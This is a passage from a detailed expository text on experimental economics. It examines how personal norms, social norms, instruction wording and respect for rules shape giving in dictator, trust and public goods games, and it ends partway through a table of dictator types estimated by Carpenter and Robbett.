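Even a perfect measure of the social norm might not capture what guides a dictator, who may instead follow a personal norm, meaning their own view of what is right. Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, measured both. Online, 250 people in Cologne rated the actions in four games, once according to society's opinion and once according to their own. About four weeks later, the same people played the games in a laboratory. When they gave the ratings, they did not know they would face these decisions themselves.

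In the standard dictator game, the two kinds of rating were closely correlated, at 0.72, but a person's two ratings of the same action still differed about half the time. This let Bašić and Verrina estimate a separate weight for each:

u(a) = β · π(a) + γ · S(a) + δ · P(a)

S(a) is how the person thinks society rates the action, and P(a) is the person's own rating. When choices were private, the estimates for the dictator game were 0.727 for β, 0.734 for γ and 1.399 for δ. The calculation that gave $5.66 in Krupka and Weber's experiment gives about €2.00 for the social norm and €3.85 for the personal one. The total is close to their figure, but about two-thirds of it comes from people's own views. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out equal weights on the two norms.

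Another group made the same choices knowing that they would later have to stand up, say their first name and read their decisions aloud. Their weight on the social norm was significantly higher, while their weight on the personal norm was about the same. The AIC scores for the dictator game show a similar pattern (the columns come from different people, so only scores within a column are comparable):

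| What the model includes besides money | Private choices | Public choices |
|---|---|---|
| Social norm | 486.0 | 360.9 |
| Personal norm | 467.5 | 376.9 |
| Both | 465.4 | 337.4 |

When people choose in private, adding personal norms to a model that already includes social norms improves its score by about 20 points, while adding social norms to a model that already includes personal norms improves it by only about 2. So some of the behavior that Krupka and Weber explain by respect for a shared norm may come from personal conviction. When people choose in public, both kinds of norm clearly contribute.

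One objection is that people might give high personal ratings to whatever they want to do. Bašić and Verrina reply that money and social norms still predict choices after the model accounts for personal ratings, and that people often choose actions they rated poorly. They also found similar weights in a further experiment where the experimenters could not link choices to names or faces, so a wish to impress them is unlikely to explain the result.

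These checks show that a personal rating is more than a ranking of what someone wants overall, but not that it is separate from a distributional preference. A person who dislikes inequality may well call an even split right and then choose it, and the estimate of δ would count this as following a personal norm. To separate the two, an experimenter would need to measure personal norms in games with the same payoffs but different actions.

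Huffman and colleagues' evaluators come closest to providing this, since they judged taking more harshly than giving when the payoffs were the same. Their answers may well include personal opinion. Bašić and Verrina found that people judge selfish choices in the standard game more leniently than they think society does, and the evaluators were similarly lenient about small gifts. But the evaluators did not play the games, and Bašić and Verrina did not study the bully game. It therefore remains unclear whether dictators in the bully game split evenly more often because of what others think or because of their own views.

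## Does wording alone change what people choose?

The bully game changes both the description and who holds the money at the start, which dictators may care about for its own sake. A stricter test keeps the starting amounts, actions and payoffs the same and changes only the words. If people care only about how the money ends up distributed, the new words should have no effect. If they care about norms, the words should matter, but only when they change how appropriate people think each action is.

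In *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, Capraro, Halpern and Perc go further, arguing that utility should depend directly on the language that describes an action. They think economics is already moving that way. Their idea is broader than norm-dependent utility, because a word could make an action more attractive without making it more appropriate. Their review lists seven regularities in experimental games and finds that distributional preferences have trouble explaining four. Three concern acts and options: people tell the truth when lying would pay, give less when they can also take, and leave games in which they would have shared. Only the seventh regularity is that behaviour depends on the wording of the instructions, "especially when they activate moral concerns".

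### Telling people which choice is nice

Some of the largest effects come from experiments in which people are told which choice is good. In *Do the Right Thing*, Capraro and Rand (2018) ran six studies with Americans on Mechanical Turk. Most of the studies used a "trade-off game", in which one person chooses between two ways of paying three people.

| Option | Chooser | Second person | Third person |
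|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13 cents | 13 cents | 13 cents |
| Efficient (larger total) | 15 cents | 23 cents | 13 cents |

With three people, Fehr and Schmidt's model averages the penalties over the two others. The equal option is worth 13 and the efficient one 15 − 4α − β, so the model predicts that a person will choose the equal option if 4α + β is above 2. Someone with α = β = 0.5 would choose it whatever the options are called.

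In the first two studies, some people could "be nice" by moving from equal payments to the efficient ones, and others by giving up 2 cents to restore equality. The third study called either the equal option "more fair" or the efficient option "more generous".

| Study | People | Chose equality when the words favoured it | Chose equality when the words favoured efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 498 | 47% | 6% |
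| Second | 379 | 49% | 9% |
| Third | 263 | 55% | 23% |

The first two studies changed the stated starting amounts as well as the wording, so they are not pure tests of wording. Everyone began with 13 cents in one version, while the three people began with 15, 23 and 13 cents in the other. Both labels in the third study were accurate, since the equal option is fairer and the efficient one more generous, but they drew attention to different facts. *How language framing shapes the perception of social norms* (Kuang and Bicchieri, 2024) lists this as one of five ways wording can change what people take the norm to be.

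People in the second and third studies also divided 10 cents in a dictator game. In the third study, when the label was "more fair", people who chose equality gave away 37 per cent of their money and people who chose efficiency gave 19 per cent. When the label was "more generous", the pattern reversed, with those who chose equality giving 14 per cent and those who chose efficiency giving 30 per cent. Generous dictators tended to choose whichever option had the favourable label. They would have favoured the equal option under either label if inequity aversion explained their gifts, or the efficient option if concern for the total payoff did.

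Capraro and Rand also tested whether the wording changed people's moral judgements. Among 369 other people who read the instructions, 77 per cent said equality was morally right when the option that restored it was labelled "being nice", and 86 per cent said efficiency was right when the efficient option had that label. In a further study, people saw the choices of five earlier participants, four of whom had chosen the same option. This had little effect compared with the label, so the label probably did not work by suggesting what most people do.

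The size of the effect is partly due to the particular payoffs used. The efficient option pays the chooser 2 cents more, so when it is also labeled as the good option, nobody has to give anything up to be nice. *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, which Capraro co-wrote, raises this objection and reports that wording still affected choices in a refined test.

A more serious difficulty is Bardsley's suspicion that dictators do what the experimenter seems to want. Capraro and Rand meant their labels to hint at the appropriate choice and studied how people responded, which is reasonable if the question is whether such cues can change behaviour. But the people who followed the hint also gave more as dictators, and Capraro and Rand conclude that a wish to do the right thing explains both behaviours. The correlation also fits Bardsley's suspicion, since a wish to please the experimenter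 could explain both.

### Changing one word

Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*, came closer to changing only the wording. Their 567 participants, also on Mechanical Turk, decided whether they or another person would get 50 cents. Because nobody could split the money, the instructions could differ by a single word. Each version used one of six verbs. For example, some people chose between "steal from the other participant" and "don't steal", and others between "give" and "don't give".

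| Verb | Share who let the other person have the money |
|---|---|
| Steal | 29.5% |
| Take | about 15% |
| Demand | about 15% |
| Donate | about 12% |
| Give | about 9% |
| Boost | 5.0% |

(The four middle figures follow from the regression coefficients that Capraro and Vanzo published.)

"Steal" made people significantly more generous than any other verb did. Most of the other differences, including the one between "give" and "take", were too small to distinguish from chance. The sample was only about 95 people per verb, so this is weak evidence that choosing between "give" and "take" doesn't matter. An experiment would need nearly 400 people per verb to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 9 to 15 per cent.

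Another 221 people rated each choice from extremely wrong to extremely right. Capraro and Vanzo subtracted the rating of the selfish choice from that of the generous one, and found that people were more generous when the verbs used had a larger difference. Norm-dependent utility predicts this, but the result rests on only six verbs, and the raters saw all six together, which may have exaggerated the contrasts. The raters also gave their own moral views, so the result cannot distinguish social norms from the personal norms that Bašić and Verrina measured.

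People in List's games gave up an estimated $1.33 for each point of appropriateness. At that rate, most people would give up the 50 cents if they judged keeping it even half a point less appropriate than giving it up, but only 14 per cent gave it up. This is further evidence that people give up less money per point when there is less to divide.

*Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment in which recipients could choose the instructions that dictators would read. Many picked wording that was likely to earn them more, so they appear to understand that wording affects how much dictators give.

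### When words say whose money it is

A verb such as "steal" implies that the money belongs to the other person, as well as expressing disapproval. Keser, Kliemt and Späth (2023), in *Charitable giving*, show how strong such an implication can be. Each of 239 students in Göttingen sat in a private cubicle with €10 in coins on the table and could leave any amount for the International Federation of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. Half of them read on a screen that the money was for them unless they decided otherwise, and the other half read that it was for the charity unless they decided otherwise. The instructions avoided the words "give", "take" and "donate".

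| What students learned about the charity | Average donation, money "for you" | Average donation, money "for the charity" |
|---|---|---|
| Little more than its name | 11.6% | 52.9% |
| A description of its work | 16.5% | 51.4% |
| The description and a video | 24.6% | 46.9% |

Keser and colleagues explain the results with a utility function that adds a pleasure in giving to a cost of departing from the norm:

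U = u(e − x) − f(x − φ) + α · g(x)

Here e is the endowment, x the donation and φ the amount that the norm prescribes. The function u gives the value of the money kept, f the discomfort of departing from the norm, and g the pleasure of giving, which counts for more when α is larger. This α is unrelated to Fehr and Schmidt's. Describing the money differently changes φ, while information about the charity raises α. A higher φ raises the donation, but by less than the increase in φ, because each additional euro is harder to give up.

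The model correctly predicts that the description will matter less once people know more about the charity. But Keser and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that the norm is higher when the money is described as "for the charity". Some of the effect may also come from inertia, since people who typed zero kept all the money in one version and donated all of it in the other. Everyone had to wait 30 seconds, which removed the advantage of answering quickly, but the stated starting point could still influence their choices.

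The coins on the table were the same in both versions, so no preference over final payoffs can explain a gap of 41 percentage points. It is less clear that the particular phrasing mattered. The words indicated who was entitled to the money, and a person who respects other people's property would react to that information however it was phrased. The result fits norm-dependent utility well and gives no particular reason to adopt the broader idea of language-based preferences.

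### The same words can carry different norms

Wording may also change the norm in opposite directions for different people. In *Rhetoric matters*, Chang, Chen and Krupka (2019) described dictator games to some participants in neutral language and to others in the politically charged language of taxes. They found that the tax wording changed both people's norms and their choices, in ways that depended on their politics. It made Democrats favour equal outcomes, and it made Republicans reluctant to redistribute even when not doing so left them with less than the other person.

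The Republicans' reluctance is hard to explain with inequity aversion, which assumes that people dislike having less than others at least as much as having more. According to the norm account, the word "tax" makes members of the two parties think of different standards.

Their result also suggests how an experiment can miss an effect. If a new wording makes half of the dictators give $1 more and the other half $1 less, the average gift stays the same. An economist who looked only at the average would conclude that the wording did nothing.

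### Labels that made no difference

In some experiments, new labels had no visible effect. Dreber and colleagues called a dictator game either a "Giving game" or a "Keeping game". In *Prosocial behavior and gender*, Espinosa and Kovářík (2015) reanalysed 663 decisions from the largest of these experiments and found no sign of a difference (p = 0.93). They left out gifts of more than half, which were unusually common. A small sample probably does not explain this null result. If each label was used about equally often, an experiment of this size would usually detect an effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation, slightly less than the average effect that Flage found for taking instead of giving.

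The labels may have been too weak. Espinosa and Kovářík note that the social meaning of "Giving" and "Keeping" is open to dispute, as Dreber and colleagues also acknowledged. They contrast these labels with an experiment by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, in which adding to the instructions that the recipient "relies on you" increased gifts significantly. That sentence comes close to stating an obligation. But each version had only 26 people, and the increase came mostly from women, though the difference between women and men was not significant.

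*Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* (Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, 2019) reports another null result, from 96 dictators in Cologne. In one version, the dictator started with the money and could transfer some to the recipient; in the other, the recipient started with it and the dictator could transfer some away. The experimenter doubled whatever the recipient ended up with. Average generosity did not differ significantly between the versions (p = 0.70). The experiment changed the starting amounts and kept the language neutral, so it does not test wording. With 48 dictators per version, it could also reliably detect only an effect more than twice as large as Flage's average.

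### Does a name change preferences or expectations?

The second half of the experiment by Goerg and colleagues is more informative. They compared the same two versions of a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two people choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each earns more by not cooperating, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. Cooperation was more than twice as high when people could transfer money to the other person as when they could transfer it to themselves. People also expected more cooperation from the other player in the version where money could be transferred to the other person.

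Expectations can change what someone chooses in this game even if their preferences stay the same. In Capraro and Rand's version, each person has 10 cents and can keep it or give it to the other person, and the experimenter doubles any money given. Someone with an α and a β of 0.5 in Fehr and Schmidt's model would give the money if they were sure the other person would too, but keep it if they were sure the other person wouldn't.

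- If the other person hands over their money, handing over is worth 20, because both end up with 20 cents. Keeping is worth 30 − 15 = 15.
- If the other person keeps their money, handing over is worth 0 − 15 = −15, and keeping is worth 10.

This person wants to do whatever the other player does. When unsure what that will be, they hand over the money only if they think the chance that the other player will do the same is above five in six. A friendly name for the game could raise that estimate and so lead people to cooperate without changing their taste for equality.

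Ellingsen and colleagues tested this explanation with a prisoner's dilemma called either the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". As Goerg and colleagues recount, the name affected choices when both people chose at once but not when one chose after the other. The second person to choose already knows what the first did, so has nothing to guess. If the name had changed how much people valued cooperation, second movers should still have responded to it. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that names help people coordinate. This would also explain why labels so often have no effect in the dictator game, where the recipient makes no choice.

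*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) supports the same conclusion with a repeated game in which some players moved before others. People contributed more when the game was called "Wall Street" than when it was called "Community", the reverse of the usual result. The difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for what players expected of each other. But that analysis cannot rule out an effect of norms. If a name changes what people think they should do, they will probably also expect others to do it, so controlling for expectations would remove part of the norm's effect. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports mixed effects of wording in group contribution games and finds that preferences and expectations both help predict contributions.

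Expectations cannot explain every effect of wording. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. If they reject it, neither person gets anything. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by Eriksson and colleagues in which people rejected fewer offers when the instructions called rejection "reducing the proposer's payoff" instead of "rejecting the proposer's offer". The person deciding has already seen the offer, so they don't need to predict what the proposer will do. Eriksson and colleagues traced the effect to judgements of what was morally right.

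Wording also affects punishment. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* compared the labels "I cooperate" and "I cheat" with the labels "A" and "B". When the labels were moral, people more often paid to punish partners who had cheated, and some of those punishers had cheated too. The labels did not affect punishment of partners who had cooperated. The moral words therefore made people harsher towards cheating rather than more spiteful in general.

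### When does a null result count against norms?

Dreber and colleagues found no detectable difference in what people gave in a "Giving game" and a "Keeping game". Inequity aversion predicts this result, and so does the norm account if people judge the same gifts alike in both games.

This defence works only if someone measures the ratings, since supporters of the norm explanation could otherwise use it to excuse any null result. It fails for the experiment by Gächter, Gerhards and Nosenzo, in which a peer's generosity changed the ratings but not the gifts. Goerg and colleagues report that describing the game as giving or taking also changed what people considered appropriate, but did not make dictators more generous.

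Even so, a change in the ratings may affect choices too little for most experiments to detect. Krupka and Weber's fitted model, for example, predicted a rise of only about 7 percentage points in even splits in the bully game. An experiment would need more than 500 dictators in each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of that size. If an experiment that large found no effect on choices even though the ratings had clearly changed, that would be strong evidence against the norm account.

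## Do people who follow pointless rules also share more?

The experiments described so far change the game and measure how the average dictator responds. The norm account also predicts how individuals will differ. It assumes each person has a norm weight, which should carry over from one situation to the next. People who care a lot about acting appropriately should therefore share more wherever sharing is the norm, and they should also obey rules that have nothing to do with sharing.

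Kimbrough and Vostroknutov designed a rule-following task to test this. If people care only about payoffs, everyone should break the rule. Obeying it costs money and helps nobody, so neither a selfish person nor an altruist has a reason to obey. An inequity-averse person should break it too, because Fehr and Schmidt assume that nobody throws money away just to reduce inequality.

### Waiting at a red light

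In an experiment at Maastricht University, each participant steered a stick figure past five red traffic lights on a screen. They started with €8 and lost 8 cents for every second the figure took to cross. The figure stopped by itself at each light, which turned green five seconds later, but the participant could press a button to walk on at once. Walking cost everyone about €2, and waiting at all five lights cost another €2. The instructions included a rule to wait for green, but no reason for it and no mention of a penalty.

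Of the 552 people who read this rule, 62.5 per cent waited at every light. Another 48 people read only that each light would turn green after five seconds, and 12.5 per cent of them waited. A distributional preference for protecting the experimenter's budget cannot explain this difference. The experimenter keeps whatever a participant loses by waiting, but someone who waited for that reason would have waited just as long without the rule.

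Besides this task, each participant played one of four games, without knowing that the researchers would connect the two.

### Sharing, rejecting and repaying

In the dictator game, 67 dictators each divided €16 and gave €4.01 on average. Those who had waited longer gave more, but the rank correlation was only 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The published p-value of 0.061 matches a one-sided test, which can detect only a positive relation. A two-sided test would give about 0.12. An experiment would need about 215 dictators to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation this small.

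The difference was larger at the extremes. The seven dictators who had waited longest gave nearly twice as much as the seven who had waited least. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov expected this because their measure is noisy. But most people obeyed at every light, so the seven longest waiters probably differed from other obedient dictators only in how slowly they pressed the button.

In the ultimatum game, 69 proposers offered part of €16 to 69 responders, who named the lowest offer they would accept. Waiting time was not significantly correlated with offers (0.11) or with the lowest acceptable offer (0.03). The result for offers is easy to explain, because even a proposer who cares nothing for norms has to offer enough to avoid rejection. The average offer was 43 per cent of the money, compared with 25 per cent in the dictator game.

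The evidence from responders is weaker. If the norm is to refuse unfair offers, people who care about norms should demand more, but only the responders at the extremes fit this prediction. The seven most obedient demanded €5 on average and the seven least obedient €2. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov later collected appropriateness ratings, and raters thought that demanding any amount up to half was about equally appropriate. Obedient responders therefore had little normative reason to demand more, which may explain the weak result.

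For the trust game, the researchers put 96 people into groups of four according to how long they had waited. One player could send up to 80 tokens to another, who received three times that amount and could return any of it. Obedient groups did not send significantly more, but they returned more. Senders in the less obedient groups lost money on average, while those in the obedient groups roughly broke even. The direct comparison between the two kinds of group was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

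The ratings partly fit this pattern. Raters saw no clear norm for how much to send, but they thought it much more appropriate to return half than to return nothing. They rated returning everything highest, but hardly anyone returned more than half, so the ratings predicted individual choices poorly in this game.

### Groups sorted by obedience

The clearest result came from a public goods game. Four people each received 50 tokens in every one of ten rounds and could put any number into a group account. Each token in the account paid half a token to every member, so a contributor lost half a token on each one contributed. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov split people eight at a time into the four who had waited longest and the other four, without telling them how the groups were chosen. In two further versions, they formed groups at random.

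| Groups | Average contribution, first round | Average contribution, tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| More obedient | 58% | 64% |
| Less obedient | 58% | 29% |
| Random, traffic lights first | 60% | 43% |
| Random, public goods game first | 60% | 41% |

There were only nine groups of each sorted kind, but the difference in how their contributions changed over time was statistically significant.

Among the 112 people in random groups, waiting time at the traffic lights had no significant relation to contributions. The obedient groups did not contribute more in the first round either. These results count against the explanations that people who wait are simply more generous or that they care less about small sums of money. In either case, they should contribute more than others whoever is in their group.

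Kimbrough and Vostroknutov conclude that the norm is to contribute as long as the others do. Obedient people can keep contributing when they are grouped together, but in a mixed group someone soon stops, and the norm then no longer requires the rest to contribute. In support of this, raters judged keeping one's tokens less harshly when the others had contributed less. Contributions in the random groups also suggest this. When the others' average contribution rose by 10 tokens, a person who had waited 25 seconds contributed about 2 tokens more in the next round, while a person who had not waited hardly changed their contribution. This difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

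The random groups do not rule out inequity aversion, which also makes people conditional cooperators. Suppose all four members contribute the same amount. Someone who holds back one token gains half a token but moves one token ahead of each of the others, which lowers their utility by β in Fehr and Schmidt's model. Anyone with a β above one half will therefore keep contributing while the others do. If the others stop, that person will stop too, to avoid falling behind. If people who wait at red lights also tend to have a high β, inequity aversion would also explain how the sorted groups behaved.

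Kimbrough and Vostroknutov reply that distributional models cannot explain why people's behaviour at the lights would be related to their behaviour in the games. A defender of inequity aversion has to assume that people who follow rules also happen to dislike inequity, whereas the norm account predicted the relation.

### Balls and buckets in five countries

Whether people wait at a traffic light may depend on local driving habits. *A Portable Method of Eliciting Respect for Social Norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2018) replaced the lights with a more abstract task. Participants dragged balls, typically 100, into two buckets on a screen. Each ball earned them 10 cents in the yellow bucket and 5 cents in the blue one, and the stated rule was to use the blue one. In all five countries studied, many people put every ball in the blue bucket and many others put every ball in the yellow one.

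| Country | People who did the ball task | Decision compared with it | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 354 | Dictator game (70 people) | 0.51 |
| Netherlands | 44 | Dictator game (44) | 0.42 |
| Canada | 238 | Dictator game (66) | 0.06 |
| Italy | 118 | Choices between a more and a less selfish split (118) | 0.41 |
| Turkey | 336 | Payments into a shared tax fund (128) | 0.22 |

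All the correlations except the Canadian one are statistically significant. The overall correlation for the three countries with a dictator game is 0.31, stronger than with the traffic lights. People who obeyed with every ball gave amounts about 14 percentage points closer to an even split than people who never obeyed. But the fully obedient were still 22 to 30 points away from an even split on average, so most of the gap remained.

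The Canadian result is hard to explain, since Canadians and Americans played the same version of the dictator game. It may be partly due to chance. In a regression, the Canadian estimate had the expected sign and was a little under half the size of the American one.

Two design features may have made the relation look stronger than it is. The dictator game used the same display of balls and buckets as the rule-following task and always came after it, so people who had just obeyed an instruction to use the less profitable bucket may have carried the habit over. In Turkey, the instructions for the tax fund also stated a non-binding rule that people should pay in all their income. The Turkish correlation therefore shows that people who obey one stated rule tend to obey another, which is a weaker claim than the norm account makes about sharing.

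The ball task also challenged the usual formula, which treats the weight a person gives to norms as separate from how appropriate an action is. When 88 Americans and Canadians did the task and rated the dictator's options, the less obedient half judged every option short of an equal split more leniently, including giving nothing. Obedient people may therefore share more because they see a stricter norm, even if they give norms no extra weight. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov suspect that the less obedient participants were excusing their own selfishness, although Erkut and colleagues found no sign that dictators bend their ratings in this way.

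### Why does anyone obey?

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) studied obedience but did not measure sharing. Its 14,034 participants were mostly Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk between 2014 and 2018. In the basic task, participants faced one traffic light that turned green after 12 seconds, while a bonus that started at $1 fell by 5 cents a second. People who waited for green typically earned about 35 cents, and people who went through on red earned about 85 cents.

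Participants were alone and anonymous, and breaking the rule hurt nobody, yet 70 per cent obeyed. Among people who first answered questions about what each choice would pay, 58 per cent obeyed, so some of the obedience probably came from people who had not thought about the money. About 60 per cent obeyed in an abstract version without a traffic light, as did about 60 per cent of students in a Nottingham laboratory. Gächter and colleagues calculate that participants gave up 48 per cent of their possible earnings, compared with about 28 per cent in the typical dictator game.

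They consider four motives for obeying a rule:

- respect for the rule itself, whatever other people do or think
- incentives, such as a penalty for breaking it
- social expectations, meaning beliefs about whether others obey and whether they would disapprove of someone who didn't
- social preferences, meaning concern for anyone whom breaking the rule would harm.

In the basic task, people earn more by breaking the rule and their choice affects nobody else, so the remaining reasons to follow it are respect for the rule and social expectations.

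Gächter and colleagues measured expectations by asking people who had not done the task. Using Krupka and Weber's matching method, they found that nearly 80 per cent of 99 raters rated obeying the rule as very appropriate and 90 per cent rated breaking it as inappropriate. Another 95 people earned a bonus if they correctly guessed what percentage of participants had obeyed, and their median guess of 60 per cent was close to the actual figure.

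To test whether expectations affect behaviour, Gächter and colleagues asked other people whether they would obey the rule in each of five scenarios, which varied either how many others disapproved of breaking it or how many obeyed it. Each person was paid according to their choice in the scenario that matched what earlier participants had thought or done. Obedience rose from 35 per cent when at most a fifth of others disapproved to 56 per cent when more than four-fifths did. It rose from 29 to 56 per cent when the scenarios varied how many others obeyed. About a fifth of people obeyed in every scenario, which the researchers take as a lower bound on respect for the rule itself. Roughly three in ten obeyed only when enough others obeyed or disapproved of breaking the rule.

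A final set of experiments added the other two motives. Breaking the rule now cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, and in two versions it could also cost participants their whole bonus.

| Consequence of breaking the rule | Obeyed in the task | Obeyed in every scenario |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 27% |
| The charity loses $1 | 61% | 39% |
| The charity loses $1, with a 10% chance of a penalty | 62% | 41% |
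| The charity loses $1, with a 90% chance of a penalty | 78% | 57% |

When breaking the rule carried a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, it still paid about 77 cents on average, compared with 35 cents for obeying. When the chance was 90 per cent, breaking the rule paid less than 10 cents on average, yet more than a fifth of people broke it.

The donation raised obedience by only 7 percentage points, but that doesn't show that people cared little about the charity, because every version stated the rule and more than half of people obeyed it even with no donation at stake. Measuring how many would wait for the charity's sake alone would require a version with the donation and no rule.

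### Respect for norms, or obedience to the experimenter?

People may obey simply because an experimenter told them to. If so, Bardsley's artefact objection would explain the link between obedience and giving, since the people most eager to do what the experimenter wants would both wait at the light and give money away.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept that their task may measure sensitivity to the experimenter's demands. But they argue that this sensitivity is itself a form of caring about norms, because it is otherwise unclear why anyone would care what an experimenter wants. Gächter and colleagues similarly reply that every rule involves a demand, so compliance with demands is what they set out to study.

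These replies work for the rule-following task but less well for the dictator game, because someone who gives to please an experimenter might not follow any sharing norm elsewhere.

Two findings suggest that people did not follow the rule only to please the experimenter. First, rule-followers did not contribute more in the random public goods groups, as they should have if they wanted to please the experimenter and thought the experimenter wanted them to contribute. Second, obedience depended on what other participants did. When Gächter and colleagues showed people the recorded movements of six others who had all broken the rule, 55 per cent obeyed, compared with 77 per cent of those who saw nobody, even though the experimenter gave both groups the same instruction.

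*Manipulation of Pro-Sociality and Rule-Following with Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (Gross, Emmerling and colleagues, 2018) shows that obeying a rule can be very different from being kind. The 103 participants dragged balls into a blue or an orange area, under a rule that always named the same colour. Obeying sometimes cost the participant money and sometimes cost a stranger money, with no benefit to anyone. Thirty-six people obeyed every time, and the type of brain stimulation participants received did not significantly affect this number. The others obeyed 98 per cent of the time when the rule led to the better payoff and 44 per cent when it led to the worse one. A generous person has no reason to leave a stranger poorer because a rule names a colour, so the task measures something other than generosity. But it is also hard to see what shared standard of appropriate behaviour the rule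 reflects, other than that people should do as instructed.

### Does caring about rules cause the giving?

Even a reliable correlation between obeying and giving would not show that respect for norms makes people give, because another trait could cause both. Gächter and colleagues found that patient people were more likely to wait at the light. The ball task does not require patience, but *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* notes that obedience in this kind of task is correlated with a personal need for structure. A liking for order may lead someone both to follow the rule and to split money evenly, since half is a tidy amount.

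People who follow pointless rules don't always share more. The relation was absent among Canadians who played the dictator role in the dictator game, and weak or absent in the ultimatum game. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* reports that rule-followers contributed more than rule-breakers in one version of a group contribution game but about the same amount in another.

One attempt to repeat the basic traffic-light result also failed. In a 2021 run on Mechanical Turk, reported in the supplement to *Why people follow rules*, only 25 per cent of 381 people obeyed. The researchers distrust this result because 60 per cent of participants had internet addresses that suggested they were hiding their location, and 40 per cent said they had done a similar task before. Among those who said the task was new to them, 32 per cent obeyed, still well below the earlier figures.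 But in replications on two other platforms, 58 per cent of Americans and 55 per cent of Swedes obeyed, so poor data is the more likely explanation for the low rate.

A better test of the link between obedience and giving would use a game where the norm is to keep the money. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's model predicts that when dictators have earned what they divide, the most and least obedient will both keep it. If obedient people are simply kinder, they should still give more than the least obedient. Neither of Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's two papers reports such an experiment.

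## How much of each motive remains when both are measured together?

People who obey pointless rules may also care how much money others end up with, so evidence for one motive doesn't rule out the other. Measuring only one motive can also exaggerate it. An economist who estimates distributional preferences but ignores norms will mistake any generosity that norms cause for an effect of those preferences. Krupka and Weber's model leaves out the recipient's payoff, so it may overstate the effect of norms instead. Carpenter and Robbett therefore measured both motives in the same set of choices.

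### Forty-five choices

In 2022, Carpenter and Robbett recruited 399 dictators and 199 raters through Prolific, an online research platform. Each dictator chose 45 times between two divisions of money with an anonymous partner. A coin toss decided whether one of the dictator's own choices or one of the partner's would count for payment. In the example from the instructions, the dictator could take $10.40 and leave the partner $6, or both could have $8.50. The equal option costs the dictator $1.90 and gives the partner $2.50 more, or 76 cents for each dollar the partner gains.

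In every choice, one option paid the dictator less than the other. This option helped the partner in some choices and hurt them in others, so the experiment could detect envy as well as generosity. In a third of the choices, the dictator would earn more than the partner under either option, and in another third, less under either option. In the rest, the dictator's choice determined who earned more. Thirty-nine of the choices came from the experiment in Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk's (2018) *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*. Carpenter and Robbett added six in which a small sacrifice would help the partner a lot, because they expected money and norms to conflict most there.

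The raters scored both options in every choice, using Krupka and Weber's matching method.

About half of the dictators also had some moral wiggle room, because they faced a timer like the one Dana, Weber and Kuang used. They could study each pair of options for as long as they liked, but if they then took too long to decide, the computer chose the option that paid them more. The computer always allowed at least five seconds and made only about 1 per cent of the decisions.

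### Estimating utility with and without norms

The model without norms is Charness and Rabin's weighted average of the two payoffs. The model with norms adds the option's average appropriateness rating, N, multiplied by the norm weight:

U = (1 − w) · x + w · y + γN

As before, x is the dictator's payoff, y is the partner's, and the weight w is ρ when the dictator is ahead and σ when the dictator is behind. Carpenter and Robbett estimated the weights with the same kind of logit model that Krupka and Weber used, and added a parameter for how consistently dictators choose the option with higher utility.

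A dictator who gives up p dollars to raise the partner's payoff by $1 loses (1 − w)p in utility and gains w, so the most they will pay is w/(1 − w) dollars. Someone with a w of one third will pay up to 50 cents. If dictators help partly because people consider it appropriate, adding N to the model should lower w, because γ now accounts for that part of the motive.

| Version | Norms in the model | ρ (ahead) | Price paid to give a poorer partner $1 | σ (behind) | γ, in cents |
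|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No timer | No | 0.336 | 51 cents | 0.076 | – |
| No timer | Yes | 0.263 | 36 cents | 0.078 | 26.5 |
| Timer | No | 0.339 | 51 cents | 0.058 | – |
| Timer | Yes | 0.216 | 28 cents | 0.096 | 49.3 |

In Carpenter and Robbett's summary, measured concern for a poorer person falls from about 52 cents to about 32 cents when norms are measured too. On these figures, norms account for roughly two-fifths of what looked like concern. The fall is clear in the version with the timer but only marginally significant in the version without it (p = 0.058).

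When the dictator has less than the partner, including norms in the model doesn't reduce the weight on the partner's payoff. On average, raters thought it slightly more appropriate not to make sacrifices for someone richer. The average dictator is still willing to pay 6 to 8 cents to give a richer partner a dollar, a small amount that the measured norm cannot explain.

The estimates also imply how much money a participant would give up to choose a very appropriate option over a very inappropriate one. In this model, the amount is 2γ/(1 − w). Carpenter and Robbett put it at about 80 cents to $1, while the weights in the table imply a wider range, from about 58 cents without the timer to $1.26 with it. Both ranges are far below the $5.66 from Krupka and Weber's model. The participants and choices were different, but part of the gap probably arises because norm compliance was the only motive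 for sharing in Krupka and Weber's model.

Including the ratings improved the model's fit less than the size of γ might suggest. It lowered the AIC by about 5 points without the timer and 27 with it. A criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily favours leaving the ratings out in the version without the timer. Allowing for three types of dictator in that version lowered the AIC by nearly 1,500 points, so differences between people account for most of what a model of the average person misses.

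### Three types of dictator

Carpenter and Robbett used a finite mixture model to find the types. The model assumes that the population has a few groups, each with its own weights, and estimates the weights and group sizes together. The researchers don't decide in advance what the groups will be like. Three groups gave the cleanest division, and the table shows them for the version without the timer.

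| Type | Share | σ, with norms | ρ, without norms | ρ, with norms | γ, in cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong altruists | 52% | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 5 (not significant) |
| Moderate altruists, or norm followers | 42% | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.08 (not significant) | 54 |
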